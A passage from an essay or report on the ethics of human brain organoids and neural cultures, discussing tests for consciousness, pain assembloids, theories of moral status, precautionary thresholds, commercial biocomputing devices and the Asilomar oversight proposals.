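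In most cases so far, the evidence about tissue has been mixed. The Pong cultures seemed to learn, but most theories imply that a flat culture is not conscious. Five-year-old organoids have mature cells, but nobody has shown that their networks are equally mature. The rat cultures are perhaps the most instructive case, because carbachol weakened their slow waves, as waking does in people, but hardly raised their PCI.

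When tests disagree, Bayne and colleagues recommend asking whether failing a particular test is informative for that system. A deaf patient's failure to follow spoken commands, for example, is not informative. They also recommend asking which test is more likely to be wrong, given how each has performed in similar populations. For the carbachol result, the measure of spontaneous activity is probably the more misleading of the two, because noise alone can make the activity more varied. But there is no similar population in which anyone knows the answer, so this judgment depends on understanding how the measures work rather than on how they have performed.

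Agreement between two tests is stronger evidence when the tests are likely to make different mistakes. In the illustrative example, 95 conscious organoids and 495 others tested positive. Suppose the laboratory gives all of them a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, about 90 of the conscious organoids and 25 of the others will test positive again, and the probability that an organoid is conscious rises from 16% after one positive result to 78% after two. But if whatever caused the first false positive also causes a second one 80% of the time, 396 of the others will test positive again, and the probability rises only to about 19%.

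Most of the measures proposed for tissue are not fully independent of one another. PCI, criticality and the complexity of spontaneous activity all depend on how strongly the neurons are connected and how easily they fire, and a laboratory would often record them with the same electrodes. PCI also grew out of integrated information theory, so a high PCI and a favourable assessment under that theory are not two independent pieces of evidence. If Lau and colleagues are right, even a learning test and a sequence test may both respond to information processing.

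Evidence about anatomy would be more independent, since researchers can identify working brainstem tissue without calculating complexity. Its relevance depends on a different theory from the one behind PCI. Researchers could also estimate how often the tests are wrong together by running them all on isolated retinas and spinal cords. If several tests regularly gave positive results there, their agreement about an organoid would be weak evidence that it is conscious, unless retinas and spinal cords are conscious too.

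## Pain, pleasure and the grounds of moral status

Even if every test indicated that an organoid was conscious, its experience might be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Step 4 of the inference requires a kind of consciousness that matters morally, and many people think this depends on whether anything feels good or bad to the tissue. Few organoid experiments address that question. The clearest exception involves an assembloid that researchers built to carry pain signals.

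### A pain pathway in a dish

When someone touches a hot stove, nerve endings in her finger fire. They belong to neurons whose cell bodies lie in the dorsal root ganglia, small clusters beside the spine. These neurons pass the signal to the spinal cord. From there it goes to the thalamus, deep in the brain, and then to the somatosensory cortex, which registers where on the body a sensation occurs.

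Sergiu Pasca and his colleagues at Stanford University rebuilt this route from human cells, in work published in *Nature* in April 2025. As Goldman (2025) explains in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment*, they grew an organoid for each of the four stations, about 2.5 millimetres across and containing close to a million cells. They placed the four in a row. After about 100 days, the organoids had fused into a chain a centimetre long, and neurons had formed working connections between neighbouring organoids.

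Waves of activity then began to travel along the chain from the sensory organoid to the cortical one without any stimulus. When the team exposed the sensory organoid to capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli peppers burn, more waves followed immediately.

The team also altered Nav1.7, a sodium channel that helps pain-sensing neurons fire. Some people inherit a version that makes them hypersensitive to pain. Hamilton (2025), in *Scientists recreate a pathway that senses pain*, reports that putting on a sweater can cause them searing pain. The assembloid produced waves more often when it had a version of the channel that causes hypersensitivity. People whose Nav1.7 does not work may be unable to feel pain. When the team disabled the channel, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a chemical that causes pain, but the other organoids no longer joined in a coordinated wave.

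The assembloid therefore reproduces a signalling difference that, in people, accompanies the difference between too much pain and none. This makes it promising for testing painkillers, but it is little evidence of feeling, because the difference begins in the sensory neurons, which have the same fault whether a patient is awake or anaesthetised. Much simpler tissue shows a similar effect. *Decoding Pain*, a review of laboratory models, describes a culture containing only sensory and spinal neurons from mice, in which drugs that block Nav1.7 and a related channel weakened the signal between the two types of neuron.

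Pasca says that the assembloid does not feel pain, because it lacks the other parts of the brain that would have to process its signals before anything felt unpleasant. The pain neuroscientist Kirsty Bannister agrees that such models "cannot model the pain experience", as Sitaraman reports in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish*. The article also says that the assembloid lacks the descending pathway that creates the feeling of pain, but this probably overstates the pathway's role. Descending pathways run from the brain to the spinal cord and strengthen or weaken incoming signals. They affect how much a person hurts, but the feeling itself seems to arise in the brain.

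### Detecting damage and minding it

Nociception is the nervous system's detection of actual or potential damage, while pain is an experience. Either can occur without the other. When the spinal cord is severed, an injury below the cut can trigger a reflex without causing pain, and an amputee may feel pain in a hand that no longer exists. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, warn against confusing the two in organoids. Their paper presents the consensus of a working group of scientists, philosophers and lawyers from the Asia-Pacific region and beyond, one of whom works for Cortical Labs.

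The sensation of pain, which has a place, a strength and a quality such as burning, can also separate from its unpleasantness. In 1997, Pierre Rainville and his colleagues hypnotized volunteers whose hands were in painfully hot water and suggested that the pain was either more or less unpleasant, while keeping the water equally hot. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres, changed with the unpleasantness, while activity in the somatosensory cortex did not. Some people with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex hidden behind the temples, have pain asymbolia. They recognize that a pinprick is painful but do not seem to mind it, and may even smile.

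Researchers also associate the unpleasantness of pain with the amygdala and parts of the brainstem that receive signals from the spinal cord. Pasca's assembloid models none of these regions. Its pathway ends in the somatosensory cortex, where activity did not change with the unpleasantness in Rainville's experiment. An organoid of cortex alone also lacks the rest of the pathway.

However, no single region seems to be essential. In 2016, Justin Feinstein and his colleagues described a man who still found pain unpleasant despite extensive damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides of his brain. Boyd notes that the adult brain has "hedonic hotspots" but processes valence in many places, and that an organoid might process it somewhere unexpected. Nobody knows which regions an organoid would need, or how closely they would have to resemble the originals.

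The absence of any one region is therefore weak evidence, but Pasca's assembloid lacks all the main candidates, so he is probably right that it does not suffer. His argument concerns only unpleasantness, though, so it does not exclude a neutral experience. It may also not hold for long, because pain researchers want to add the missing parts next. Bannister would like a model that includes the descending pathways, which start partly in the brainstem, and Kathuria's laboratory has already joined a brainstem organoid to others. Ishida and colleagues cite Pasca's assembloid as a sign that planning for sentience is no longer mere speculation. They suggest paying particular attention to organoids that reproduce the brain's reward pathways.

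### Could random stimulation be unpleasant?

A culture that missed the ball in Pong received random pulses, and its neurons seemed to change their firing in ways that made the pulses rarer. Animals often respond this way to unpleasant experiences, so it is reasonable to wonder whether the pulses felt bad. In the free energy principle, however, "avoiding" an input only means acting in ways that make it less frequent.

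Unpredictability can bother people and animals even when nothing hurts. In 2007, Cyril Herry and his colleagues played harmless tones to mice and human volunteers. Irregularly timed tones produced more sustained activity in the amygdala than regular ones and made both species behave more anxiously. But a flat culture of cortical neurons has no amygdala. People also often enjoy unpredictability, as in jokes and card games, so surprise is not always unpleasant.

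Several experiments could provide evidence:

- Researchers could compare random pulses with regular ones of the same voltage, rate and duration. If the neurons learned equally well from both, unpredictability would not be what they were avoiding.
- They could look for trade-offs. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel found that hermit crabs were more likely to abandon their shells after a small electric shock if the shell was of a less preferred type. A culture could have a way to stop the random pulses that also cost it something it usually fired to obtain.
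- They could add a painkiller. If it weakened learning from random pulses but not from other feedback, the two kinds of feedback would at least work differently.

None of these results would be decisive. An isolated spinal cord also learns to avoid shocks, a few lines of software can trade off one input against another, and a drug that quiets neurons may disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to unpleasantness. Random pulses seem unlikely to be unpleasant for a flat culture, because it has none of the main brain systems associated with unpleasantness and most theories imply that it has no experiences. The same three results would be more worrying in an assembloid with amygdala and brainstem tissue.

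### A number without content

Doctors and scientists measure pain through reports and behaviour. Kreitmair gives the usual examples in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*: patients rate their pain on a ten-point scale, babies wince and cry, and researchers score the facial expressions of mice. An organoid cannot give reports or make facial expressions. Researchers have connected organoids to pieces of mouse spinal cord and made the attached muscle contract, but Kreitmair compares such movements to the behaviour of an alien. They might correspond to experiences, but nobody knows how to match the two.

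PCI cannot replace that dictionary because it compresses a pattern of activity into one number. Kreitmair thinks the main theories of consciousness are not much better. The workspace theory, for example, predicts which regions are active when a person is conscious of something, but not in enough detail to show what the experience is like. The same limitation applies to criticality and to tests with unexpected sequences. Most of the evidence about consciousness in tissue therefore concerns whether there is an experience, and very little concerns whether the experience is good or bad.

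### Sentience, or any experience at all

How much this gap matters depends on what gives an entity moral status. The most common answer is sentience. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* cites Jeremy Bentham, who thought the important question was whether a being can suffer, and Peter Singer, who said that "pain is pain". The reasoning is that an entity matters morally only if its life can go better or worse for it. If nothing feels good or bad to a culture, it is hard to see how anyone could harm it.

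Ishida and colleagues report that their group broadly agrees that sentience is an important basis for moral status, but they describe the status of entities with only neutral experiences as controversial. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* connects this controversy to theories of welfare. If welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, an organoid with only neutral experiences has no welfare to protect. Some philosophers think that knowledge or getting what one wants also contributes to welfare, but a neutral experience does not obviously involve either.

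Sentience alone would not settle how people should treat an organoid. Singer thinks killing a chicken is less serious than killing a person, and Jeff McMahan says the same of a cow, although he finds it less plausible that a cow's physical suffering matters less than a person's equivalent suffering. By analogy, people might have a strong duty not to hurt a sentient organoid but only a weak duty to keep it alive. Sentience would not automatically rule out research either. Laboratories experiment on mice, which are certainly sentient, and Ishida and colleagues argue that it would be inconsistent to accept those experiments while banning research on organoids because they might be sentient.

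Others think that any experience gives an entity some moral status. In *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) describe an "existentialist view", on which a conscious being has value simply by existing as a conscious being, so ending its existence destroys something of value. They set the view aside because few people hold or discuss it.

David Chalmers argues that valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience, cannot be all that matters morally. He imagines Vulcans, beings who perceive and think but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion, and thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. This is a good objection to the claim that moral status requires sentience in the sense of valenced experience. It less clearly supports moral status for a neural culture, because Vulcans also reason and have goals,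 and killing one would end its projects as well as its experiences. Someone could object to killing a Vulcan for that reason and still think that nobody wrongs a culture by ending a simple, neutral experience, such as that of a hum.

### Kreitmair's argument about degrees

Many people think that moral status comes in degrees, so that a mouse matters but a person matters more. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* adopts a view of this kind, in which an entity has partial status in proportion to capacities such as consciousness, sentience, rationality and the ability to form preferences.

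Kreitmair describes how easily this idea combines with PCI. Neurologists often place conscious states on a scale from coma to full wakefulness, and Casali and colleagues describe PCI as sensitive to graded changes in a person's level of consciousness. If a higher level of consciousness gives an entity a higher moral status, and a higher status calls for more protection in research, then a laboratory could measure an organoid's PCI to work out how much protection it deserves.

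Kreitmair calls this picture neat but thinks it rests on a mistake, because in her view consciousness has no degrees. Either there is something it is like to be in a state or there isn't. An experience can be dim, simple or blurred, but a person who has a dim experience has it fully. She quotes Tim Bayne and his colleagues, who say that a sighted person may be conscious of more than a blind person but is not more conscious. If there are no levels of consciousness, neither moral status nor protection can depend on them.

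Kreitmair replaces levels with the content of experience. She asks the reader to imagine an entity that can experience only light or dark, and another that can have a thousand different experiences. Neither one behaves in any way. She thinks the death of the second would be a greater loss, because experiencing is valuable in itself and the second is capable of more of it. In her view, an entity's consciousness-based moral status therefore depends on how many distinct experiences it can have and how complex they are. An experience can be complex because, for example, it combines several senses, seems to continue through time or includes a sense of self.

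She is reluctant to treat pleasure and suffering as special grounds for moral status. She suggests that a bad feeling may be less bad for an entity with no sense of time passing, and it is not obvious that such a feeling would matter more than an experience of blue.

Her view still allows degrees of moral status, but they depend on the richness of experience rather than its level. Defenders of the level-based view could accept this and reply that they had always used "level" loosely to mean richness. They would then have to show that PCI measures richness, which is doubtful because it measures the complexity of a response to one kind of pulse, not how many experiences a system can have.

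Kreitmair's treatment of valence is less convincing. Suppose that one entity can experience a thousand shades of colour and nothing else, while another can experience only agony. If a laboratory could protect only one, most people would choose the second, though it has far fewer possible experiences. Kreitmair could answer that agony without any sense of duration is not really agony. That may be right, but a moment of severe pain seems bad even if the person never remembers it. Doctors would still give a painkiller to a patient who had taken a drug that prevents memories from forming. That patient does feel time passing during the procedure, though, so the example does not fully settle whether agony requires a sense of duration.

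Kreitmair concludes that people will probably never learn enough about consciousness in organoids to determine how much protection organoids should get. She thinks the rules will need a different basis, probably a judgment about how much risk researchers should take of getting an organoid's moral status wrong.

*Dimensions of Consciousness and the Moral Status of Brain Organoids* (2024) identifies four qualities that ground moral status, instead of using a single scale: evaluative stance, self-directedness, agency and other-directedness. It suggests adapting for organoids the methods that researchers use, or could use, to study dimensions of consciousness in animals. A high complexity score alone would not establish any of the four qualities. The paper concludes that it is too soon to attribute any moral status to organoids.

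### From whether to what kind

Niikawa and colleagues are more optimistic about learning what an organoid's experiences would be like. They think nobody can currently determine whether organoids are conscious, so they propose assuming consciousness as a precaution. Researchers can then ask what kinds of experience an organoid could have, which would depend on its physiological states, the stimuli it responds to, the structure of its networks and its cognitive functions.

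They explain the assumption's role with an analogy. If someone knows that a box contains ice cream, a smell of vanilla is good evidence that the ice cream is vanilla. Without that knowledge, the smell might come from a cake. Similarly, sensitivity to light would not show that an organoid is conscious, but if the organoid is conscious, this sensitivity suggests that it might have simple visual experiences, such as a flash followed by darkness. A conscious organoid that resembled the brain's limbic system, which is important for emotion, might have primitive emotions.

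The method suggests that Pasca's assembloid, if conscious, would feel something like burning, because it responds to capsaicin and contains somatosensory tissue. It lacks the regions associated with unpleasantness, which suggests that the sensation would not bother it. Its experience would then resemble that of a person with pain asymbolia.

This inference is fragile, because a brain region may work differently in isolation than in a whole brain. Niikawa and colleagues acknowledge this for an isolated visual cortex, but argue that, if it is conscious, visual experience is the most plausible kind for it to have. That may be true, but visual experience could still be improbable. They call their inferences highly speculative.

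Their proposal divides conscious organoids into those that can have experiences with valence and those that cannot, and would limit research only on the former. Among these, it would give more consideration to organoids with more sophisticated valenced experiences. They admit the boundary is hard to find. Present organoids are unlikely to feel bodily pain, but they might have some primitive good or bad feeling that is not a sensation.

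### Whether human cells make a difference

Andrea Lavazza also appeals to the tissue's human origin. On this kind of view, an organoid grown from human cells deserves consideration that an otherwise identical one grown from rat cells might not. Human origin could matter by itself or only once the tissue has some consciousness.

The first version is hard to defend. Kreitmair points out that researchers also grow human liver, kidney and pancreas organoids, and that the ethical debate about them concerns matters such as the donor's consent. Hardly anyone thinks a laboratory owes anything to the liver organoid itself. Brain tissue removed during surgery is an even closer comparison. According to *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, this tissue can be larger and much more mature than an organoid, and may even have helped form memories, but people generally treat it as having no moral status.

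Supporters sometimes point out that most people think patients in a permanent vegetative state matter, even if they will never be conscious again. One possible reason is that these patients are members of the human species. But a patient's importance does not automatically extend to an organoid grown from her skin, which is made of human cells, as a wart is, but is not a human being.

These examples don't count against the second version, since nobody supposes that a liver organoid has experiences. But its defenders must explain why the same experience should count for more in human tissue than in rat tissue. One answer appeals to relationships. Ishida and colleagues mention philosophical traditions in which an entity's worth depends on its relationships, and report that some people feel a special connection to organoids grown from their own cells. That connection may well give a laboratory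 duties to the donor, but it doesn't settle whether the laboratory also has duties to the organoid, especially if the donor doesn't know the organoid exists.

### One culture, several duties

Suppose a laboratory has a culture of human neurons with a high PCI, and researchers have somehow established that a high PCI indicates consciousness in such tissue, so the culture is conscious. The researchers have also looked for valence and found no sign of it. The laboratory wants to stimulate the culture with random pulses for an hour and then throw it away.

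Someone who thinks that only sentience matters has no objection to either plan for the culture's sake, as long as the search for valence was good enough. Someone who thinks that any consciousness matters may accept the pulses, since they do not feel bad, but would want a reason for ending the culture's experience. On the neat picture, the culture deserves more protection than one with a lower score. If its PCI were 0.55, it would have the same consciousness-based status as a healthy, awake person, which almost nobody would accept. A defender could say that people also have status for other reasons, such as their plans and relationships, but then the score explains little of why people matter.

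| What gives moral status | What the laboratory owes the culture | Measurements that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Nothing, unless it can feel good or bad | Working circuits for valence, trade-offs, effects of painkillers |
| Any consciousness | A reason before ending its experience | Better tests of whether it is conscious |
| Level of consciousness | Protection in proportion to its score | PCI or another measure of level |
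| Richness of experience (Kreitmair) | Something, but nobody knows how much | Evidence of what it experiences and how varied this is |
| The four qualities | Nothing yet | Tests for evaluative stance, self-directedness, agency and other-directedness |
| Human origin together with consciousness | More than it owes the same culture made from rat cells | The source of the cells, and tests of consciousness |

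All six rows start from the same recording. More data could change what people conclude under their own view, but not which view they hold. For example, a second PCI measurement might matter a great deal to someone who believes in levels, but someone who cares only about sentience would learn almost nothing from it.

### What a measurement can rule out

A measurement can show that a moral principle does not apply to a particular case, but it cannot show which principles are correct. For example, weighing a lorry can show that it is under a bridge's ten-tonne limit, but not whether the limit should be ten tonnes or whether the rule should concern height instead. Similarly, good evidence that a culture cannot feel anything bad would show that a duty not to make sentient beings suffer does not apply to it. That evidence would leave open whether people also have duties to beings with neutral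 experiences.

Ishida and colleagues write that people widely agree that sentience is sufficient for moral status, if not necessary. If it is only sufficient, finding no valence in the culture removes one reason to protect it, but there may be others. The finding would show that the culture has no moral status only if sentience were necessary, and Chalmers uses his Vulcans to argue that it isn't.

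Facts can still count against a principle indirectly. Someone may hold it because of a factual belief that turns out to be wrong. The neat picture, for instance, assumes that consciousness has levels and that PCI measures them, and both assumptions can be criticized without any moral argument. A measurement can also show that a principle has a consequence its supporters find hard to accept. A high PCI score in a thin layer of neurons might do this, and supporters would then have to give up the principle or accept the consequence.

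## Acting on uncertain evidence

Laboratories and companies have to decide how to treat neural tissue before anyone knows whether it is sentient, and before people agree on what they would owe it if it were. Under a precautionary approach, they would protect the tissue once its sentience became a credible enough possibility. People disagree mostly about what "credible enough" means. *Neural Organoids* (2026), a paper in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, argues that much depends on what "possible" is taken to mean. It can mean that nobody can rule something out, and in that sense it is possible that a kidney organoid is conscious, though hardly anyone would give it a painkiller. It can also mean that there is a real chance of something.

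### Four thresholds for precaution

Koplin and Savulescu (2020) argue in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* that researchers may treat an organoid like other human tissue until it could plausibly be conscious, and that after that they have to take its welfare into account.

Koplin and Savulescu provisionally decide when to protect a brain organoid by comparing it with a fetus. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks of pregnancy and the start of pain at about 30. Koplin and Savulescu think nobody can rule out sentience at 20 weeks, so they would protect any organoid that resembles a fetal brain of that age or older.

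Whether an organoid reaches Koplin and Savulescu's threshold, the brain of a 20-week fetus, depends on which features researchers compare. Some organoids would already reach it on gene activity, but Koplin and Savulescu mean anatomy, and no organoid has the anatomy of a 20-week fetal brain. The 20-week figure is also open to dispute. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, proposes taking the possibility of fetal sentience seriously from the start of the second trimester, at about 13 weeks.

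Once an organoid has crossed the line, Koplin and Savulescu would allow an experiment only if:

- the expected benefits outweigh the costs, including harm to the organoid;
- researchers could not reach the same goal with tissue that is not conscious;
- they use as few organoids as possible;
- the organoids have no greater capacity for suffering than the research requires;
- the researchers minimize suffering, for example by giving an anaesthetic;
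- they cause no severe, long-term suffering, unless a critically important goal requires it.

Koplin and Savulescu adapted these conditions from principles for animal research. They do not think consciousness gives an organoid an absolute right to life, since laboratories also experiment on conscious mice. They add stricter conditions for organoids that might develop advanced mental abilities, such as mature ones that interact with an environment. Researchers would have to screen these organoids for such abilities and meet the resulting needs, which might include company.

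Birch's central concept is the "sentience candidate", a system for which the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be detailed enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Under Birch's rule, anyone whose decisions could make a sentience candidate suffer must consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk.

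A system that isn't a sentience candidate may still be an "investigation priority", meaning that further research could plausibly make it a candidate and that people are already affecting it in ways that might then call for precautions. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends asking which of these categories, if any, a system belongs to, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

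In an article on organoids, Birch lists five views about the neural basis of sentience that he considers realistic. The strictest limits sentience to brains with mechanisms that only primates have. The most generous extends it to animals in which the midbrain, or a structure with a similar function in insects, combines information. A system can be a candidate for sentience if just one of these views implies that it is sentient. Birch leaves out the full version of integrated information theory, which he considers speculative and unsupported by evidence, so a culture would not become a candidate just because that theory implies it is sentient.

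He proposes a "brainstem rule" for organoids. An organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial substitute for one, that regulates its arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The rule does not rule out other ways for an organoid to become a candidate.

Once a system is a candidate, Birch would have an informed, democratic process, such as a citizens' panel, choose the precautions. The panel would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. For organoids, he suggests considering a ban on creating that type of organoid, or a licensing system like the one for animal research. Consistency matters here because researchers could use organoids that may be sentient in place of mice, which certainly are sentient.

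Croxford and Bayne set a more demanding condition. They think people should take precautions towards a class of entities only if its consciousness is a live possibility on assumptions that experts broadly accept. Newborn babies, some patients with severe brain damage and many animals meet this condition. Support from a single theory is not enough, because some theories allow that even thermostats could be conscious.

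*Neural Organoids* would permit restrictions only once there is a non-trivial empirical likelihood that a given type of organoid can have experiences with valence. The paper concludes that present organoids do not meet this standard and probably will not in the near to medium term. Its warning signs are features of the tissue that match the predictions of more than one theory, such as working circuits between the thalamus and the cortex, or responses to stimulation that exceed an accepted PCI threshold. Until such signs appear, the paper argues, regulation on grounds of sentience is unnecessary. As they accumulate, safeguards could increase from monitoring and independent review to a ban.

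Wood and colleagues argue that technical limits on organoids may soon disappear. This is a stronger objection to the paper's forecast than to its threshold, because someone could accept the threshold and still expect organoids to reach it soon.

The four proposals also concern different capacities. Koplin and Savulescu's threshold and Croxford and Bayne's are about consciousness, while Birch and *Neural Organoids* require possible valence. An organoid that could have only neutral experiences would therefore meet the first two thresholds but not the others. In practice this might make little difference to Koplin and Savulescu's proposal, since most of their restrictions concern suffering.

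### One commercial device under four rules

Suppose a company sells a device containing a flat culture of a million human cortical neurons. Software connects the culture to a simulated game in a closed loop, and the customer chooses what stimulation follows a mistake. None of the proposals discusses exactly this device, but each can be applied to it.

The culture would fall below Koplin and Savulescu's threshold on their anatomical comparison, because a thin layer of cells looks nothing like a fetal brain. The closed loop complicates this a little, since they link advanced mental abilities to interaction with an environment. But their stricter conditions apply in addition to those for conscious organoids, so a culture that could not plausibly be conscious should not need screening. Screening might be necessary if the same software were connected to much more mature tissue.

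Like the culture, a bee has about a million neurons, and Birch considers bees sentience candidates. But he does not think neuron count alone is much evidence of sentience. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet people born without a cerebellum are conscious. The culture has no brainstem, so it is not a candidate under the brainstem rule. It might be an investigation priority, since customers can stimulate it however they like, but more research is unlikely to make a flat culture qualify as a candidate.

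The culture may also not meet the other part of Birch's definition, because nobody knows what would be good or bad for it. For example, a company that replaced random pulses with no stimulation as a precaution could conceivably make the culture worse off, since Koplin and Savulescu mention sensory deprivation as a possible cause of suffering.

Croxford and Bayne are sceptical about isolated organoids, but they write that there may be a strong case for precaution with organoids connected to a computer or robot. They had assembloids in mind, however, and it is hard to find a widely accepted assumption that would make a flat culture a serious candidate for consciousness. The device therefore probably fails their condition, but they give less reason to be confident of this than they do for an isolated organoid.

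*Neural Organoids* gives the clearest answer, that the company needs no restrictions for the culture's sake. The paper does not treat performance on a task as evidence of sentience. Few people think smartphones are sentient, though they can do far more than play Pong.

The rules differ more once the company changes the device:

| Change | Koplin and Savulescu | Birch | Croxford and Bayne | *Neural Organoids* |
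|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many neurons | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Cortical tissue with the anatomy of a 20-week fetal cortex | Probably restrictions | Not a candidate under the brainstem rule alone | Stronger case, but undecided | Not enough by itself |
| A working brainstem or substitute that produces sleep and waking | Restrictions if consciousness becomes plausible | Sentience candidate | Stronger case, but undecided | Not enough unless more than one theory supports sentience |
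| A high PCI | Relevant if the measure is valid for tissue | Does not meet the brainstem rule | Hard to interpret without a valid cut-off | A warning sign if there is an accepted threshold |

The substitute for a brainstem is particularly relevant to commercial devices. A company might use software and drugs to keep tissue active for part of the day and quiet for the rest, simply because the tissue worked better that way. It would be debatable whether this schedule regulated arousal in Birch's sense. If it did, a software update could make an organoid a sentience candidate without any change in its cells.

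If a device did cross one of the lines, a company might find it harder than a medical laboratory to meet Koplin and Savulescu's conditions. Epilepsy research may need living human neurons, but an ordinary computer can play a game or sort data. The company would need a benefit that silicon could not provide. Lower energy use might count if the saving were large enough to justify the possible harm.

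### Why many cultures do not average out the risk

Suppose that a company makes 10,000 cultures of one type, and that there is a 0.1% chance that cultures of this type are sentient. Multiplying the two numbers gives the expected number of sentient cultures, which is ten. It does not follow that about ten of the cultures are sentient, because the 0.1% chance applies to the type as a whole and not to each culture independently.

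The 0.1% expresses uncertainty about whether a flat network of cortical neurons is enough for sentience, and the answer is the same for all 10,000 cultures. There is therefore a 99.9% chance that the company harms no sentient culture and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 are sentient. The previous estimate would be reasonable if sentience instead occurred at random, like a fault on a production line.

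| | If sentience occurred at random | If the cultures are all alike |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sentient cultures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none is sentient | About 1 in 22,000 | 99.9% |
| Chance that all are sentient | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Effect of making 20,000 instead | About 20 sentient cultures | The same 0.1% chance, but of 20,000 |

Insurers face this problem with floods. House fires mostly happen independently, so a company that insures enough houses can predict its yearly claims. But a flood may damage every house in a valley at once, so insuring more houses in the same valley increases the company's losses in its worst year.

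The average is ten in both columns, so someone who cares only about the average would treat the two cases the same. Someone especially worried about the worst outcome would be more concerned if the cultures are all alike. Someone who ignores very small chances would do nothing in that case, but would act if sentience occurred at random, because some harm would then be almost certain.

The example also shows that a cheap precaution can be worthwhile even if it will probably achieve nothing. Suppose that gentler stimulation costs $5 per culture, or $50,000 in total, and has a 0.1% chance of protecting 10,000 sentient cultures. Otherwise the money is wasted. The company would protect an average of 10 sentient cultures, at $5,000 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the stimulation would have hurt them, but the precaution is easier to justify than abandoning a useful product.

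If cultures of a type are alike, convincing evidence about a few would apply to the rest, so companies have a reason to investigate a type before making thousands of it. Organoids vary more than flat cultures, so perhaps only some organoids of a type would be sentient. Their risks would still be linked, because they all depend on which theory of sentience is right. If the right theory implied that half of 10,000 organoids were sentient, the bad outcome would be 5,000 sentient ones.

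None of the four proposals gives a minimum probability, so they do not establish whether 0.1% is enough to justify precautions. Birch thinks nobody can put a precise, agreed probability on sentience in an organoid. He expects review boards to weigh the risk only in broad terms.

### The objection from speculative ethics

Harris and colleagues (2026) object that speculation about consciousness in organoids draws attention away from more immediate ethical problems. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a similar complaint about nanotechnology in 2007. He noticed that people started by imagining what might one day be possible and soon discussed it as if it required action now. In the same way, an ethics committee might spend its meeting on whether random pulses bother a culture and never ask whether the donor agreed to let her cells be used in a computer.

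*Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, a September 2026 report from the Asilomar Conference, describes several more immediate problems. Researchers transplant human organoids into the brains of animals, which can certainly suffer. Clinics might sell unproven organoid treatments to desperate families, as some have done with stem cells. Organoids could also help someone develop weapons that attack the nervous system. Some donors who support general stem cell research may object to brain organoids, and more may object to biological computers. A call published in *Nature* in July 2026 also addressed donor consent.

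Defenders of research on consciousness reply that tests must be ready before anyone needs them. Researchers do not know the error rates of any test in tissue, and tests such as the pulse sequences that Melloni and Dehaene propose are still at an early stage. Suppose validating a test takes ten years and a laboratory grows an organoid with a working brainstem in five. If researchers start on the test only then, they will have no valid way to examine the organoid for ten years. The Asilomar report likewise recommends setting up monitoring while the risk is still theoretical.

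This is a good reason to develop tests and keep track of what laboratories can make. It does not justify restricting work on flat cultures today, and Harris and colleagues' objection is stronger against such restrictions than against testing and tracking. Practical guidelines also need not compete much with work on harder questions, such as the threshold for concern. The Asilomar report recommends drafting the guidelines now while academics work separately on those questions. A register of which tissue each organization uses, and for what, would help with both, for example, by making it easier to check donors' consent and to notice when the tissue becomes more complex.

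### Present guidelines and the Asilomar proposals

The main international guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. Under the 2021 version, researchers only have to report some categories of research, while others need approval from a specialized committee and a few are prohibited. According to the Asilomar Conference report, work on neural organoids in a dish only has to be reported, however complex the tissue is. The report adds that the 2021 guidelines did not fully address assembloids, and that the society has made only three substantial revisions in 18 years.

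American universities have committees that review research on people and animals, and some have one for stem cell research. These committees assess submitted projects one at a time. They are not set up to notice when many small advances in different laboratories have together produced something new.

The conference met from 10 to 12 November 2025 at Asilomar in California, where scientists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. The participants included scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists. They thought current organoids were unlikely to be sentient, partly because these organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers consider essential for consciousness in mammals.

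The participants agreed that the field urgently needs continuing monitoring. One working group pointed out that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is being done, because no central record exists. A monitoring team would follow publications, conferences and funding, and would stay in contact with laboratories to learn about unpublished work.

Participants also proposed that certain combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger an ethical review instead of a report, but they did not specify which. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show evidence of sentience, and tracking sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli and signs of internal representations. Oscillations and responses to stimuli would be poor triggers by themselves, because simple cultures also produce slow rhythms and any living network of neurons responds to a strong enough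 pulse. A committee that used them would have to review almost everything.

Most working groups preferred guidance to binding regulation. They wanted a continuing international system but did not decide whether to create a new body or use existing ones. Journals could require proof of ethical review, and funders could make grants conditional on following the guidance. The report recommends taking two to three years to draft guidelines, set up monitoring and design a permanent organization.

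None of the arrangements the report describes uses a neural measurement as a trigger. A laboratory that measured a very high PCI in an organoid would have the same duty to report its work as it had before.

Some of the proposed thresholds could use measurements. Koplin and Savulescu support developing measures like PCI, but rely on anatomy until these are ready. *Neural Organoids* mentions PCI thresholds, but no accepted threshold exists for tissue. Birch's brainstem rule may be the easiest to apply, since an electrode array could detect regular alternation between sleep-like and wake-like activity. Researchers would have to record for days, because recording for a few minutes each week, as in Trujillo and colleagues' study, could not reveal a daily cycle. They would also have to show that a brainstem or a substitute was regulating the activity.

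### Companies outside biomedical review

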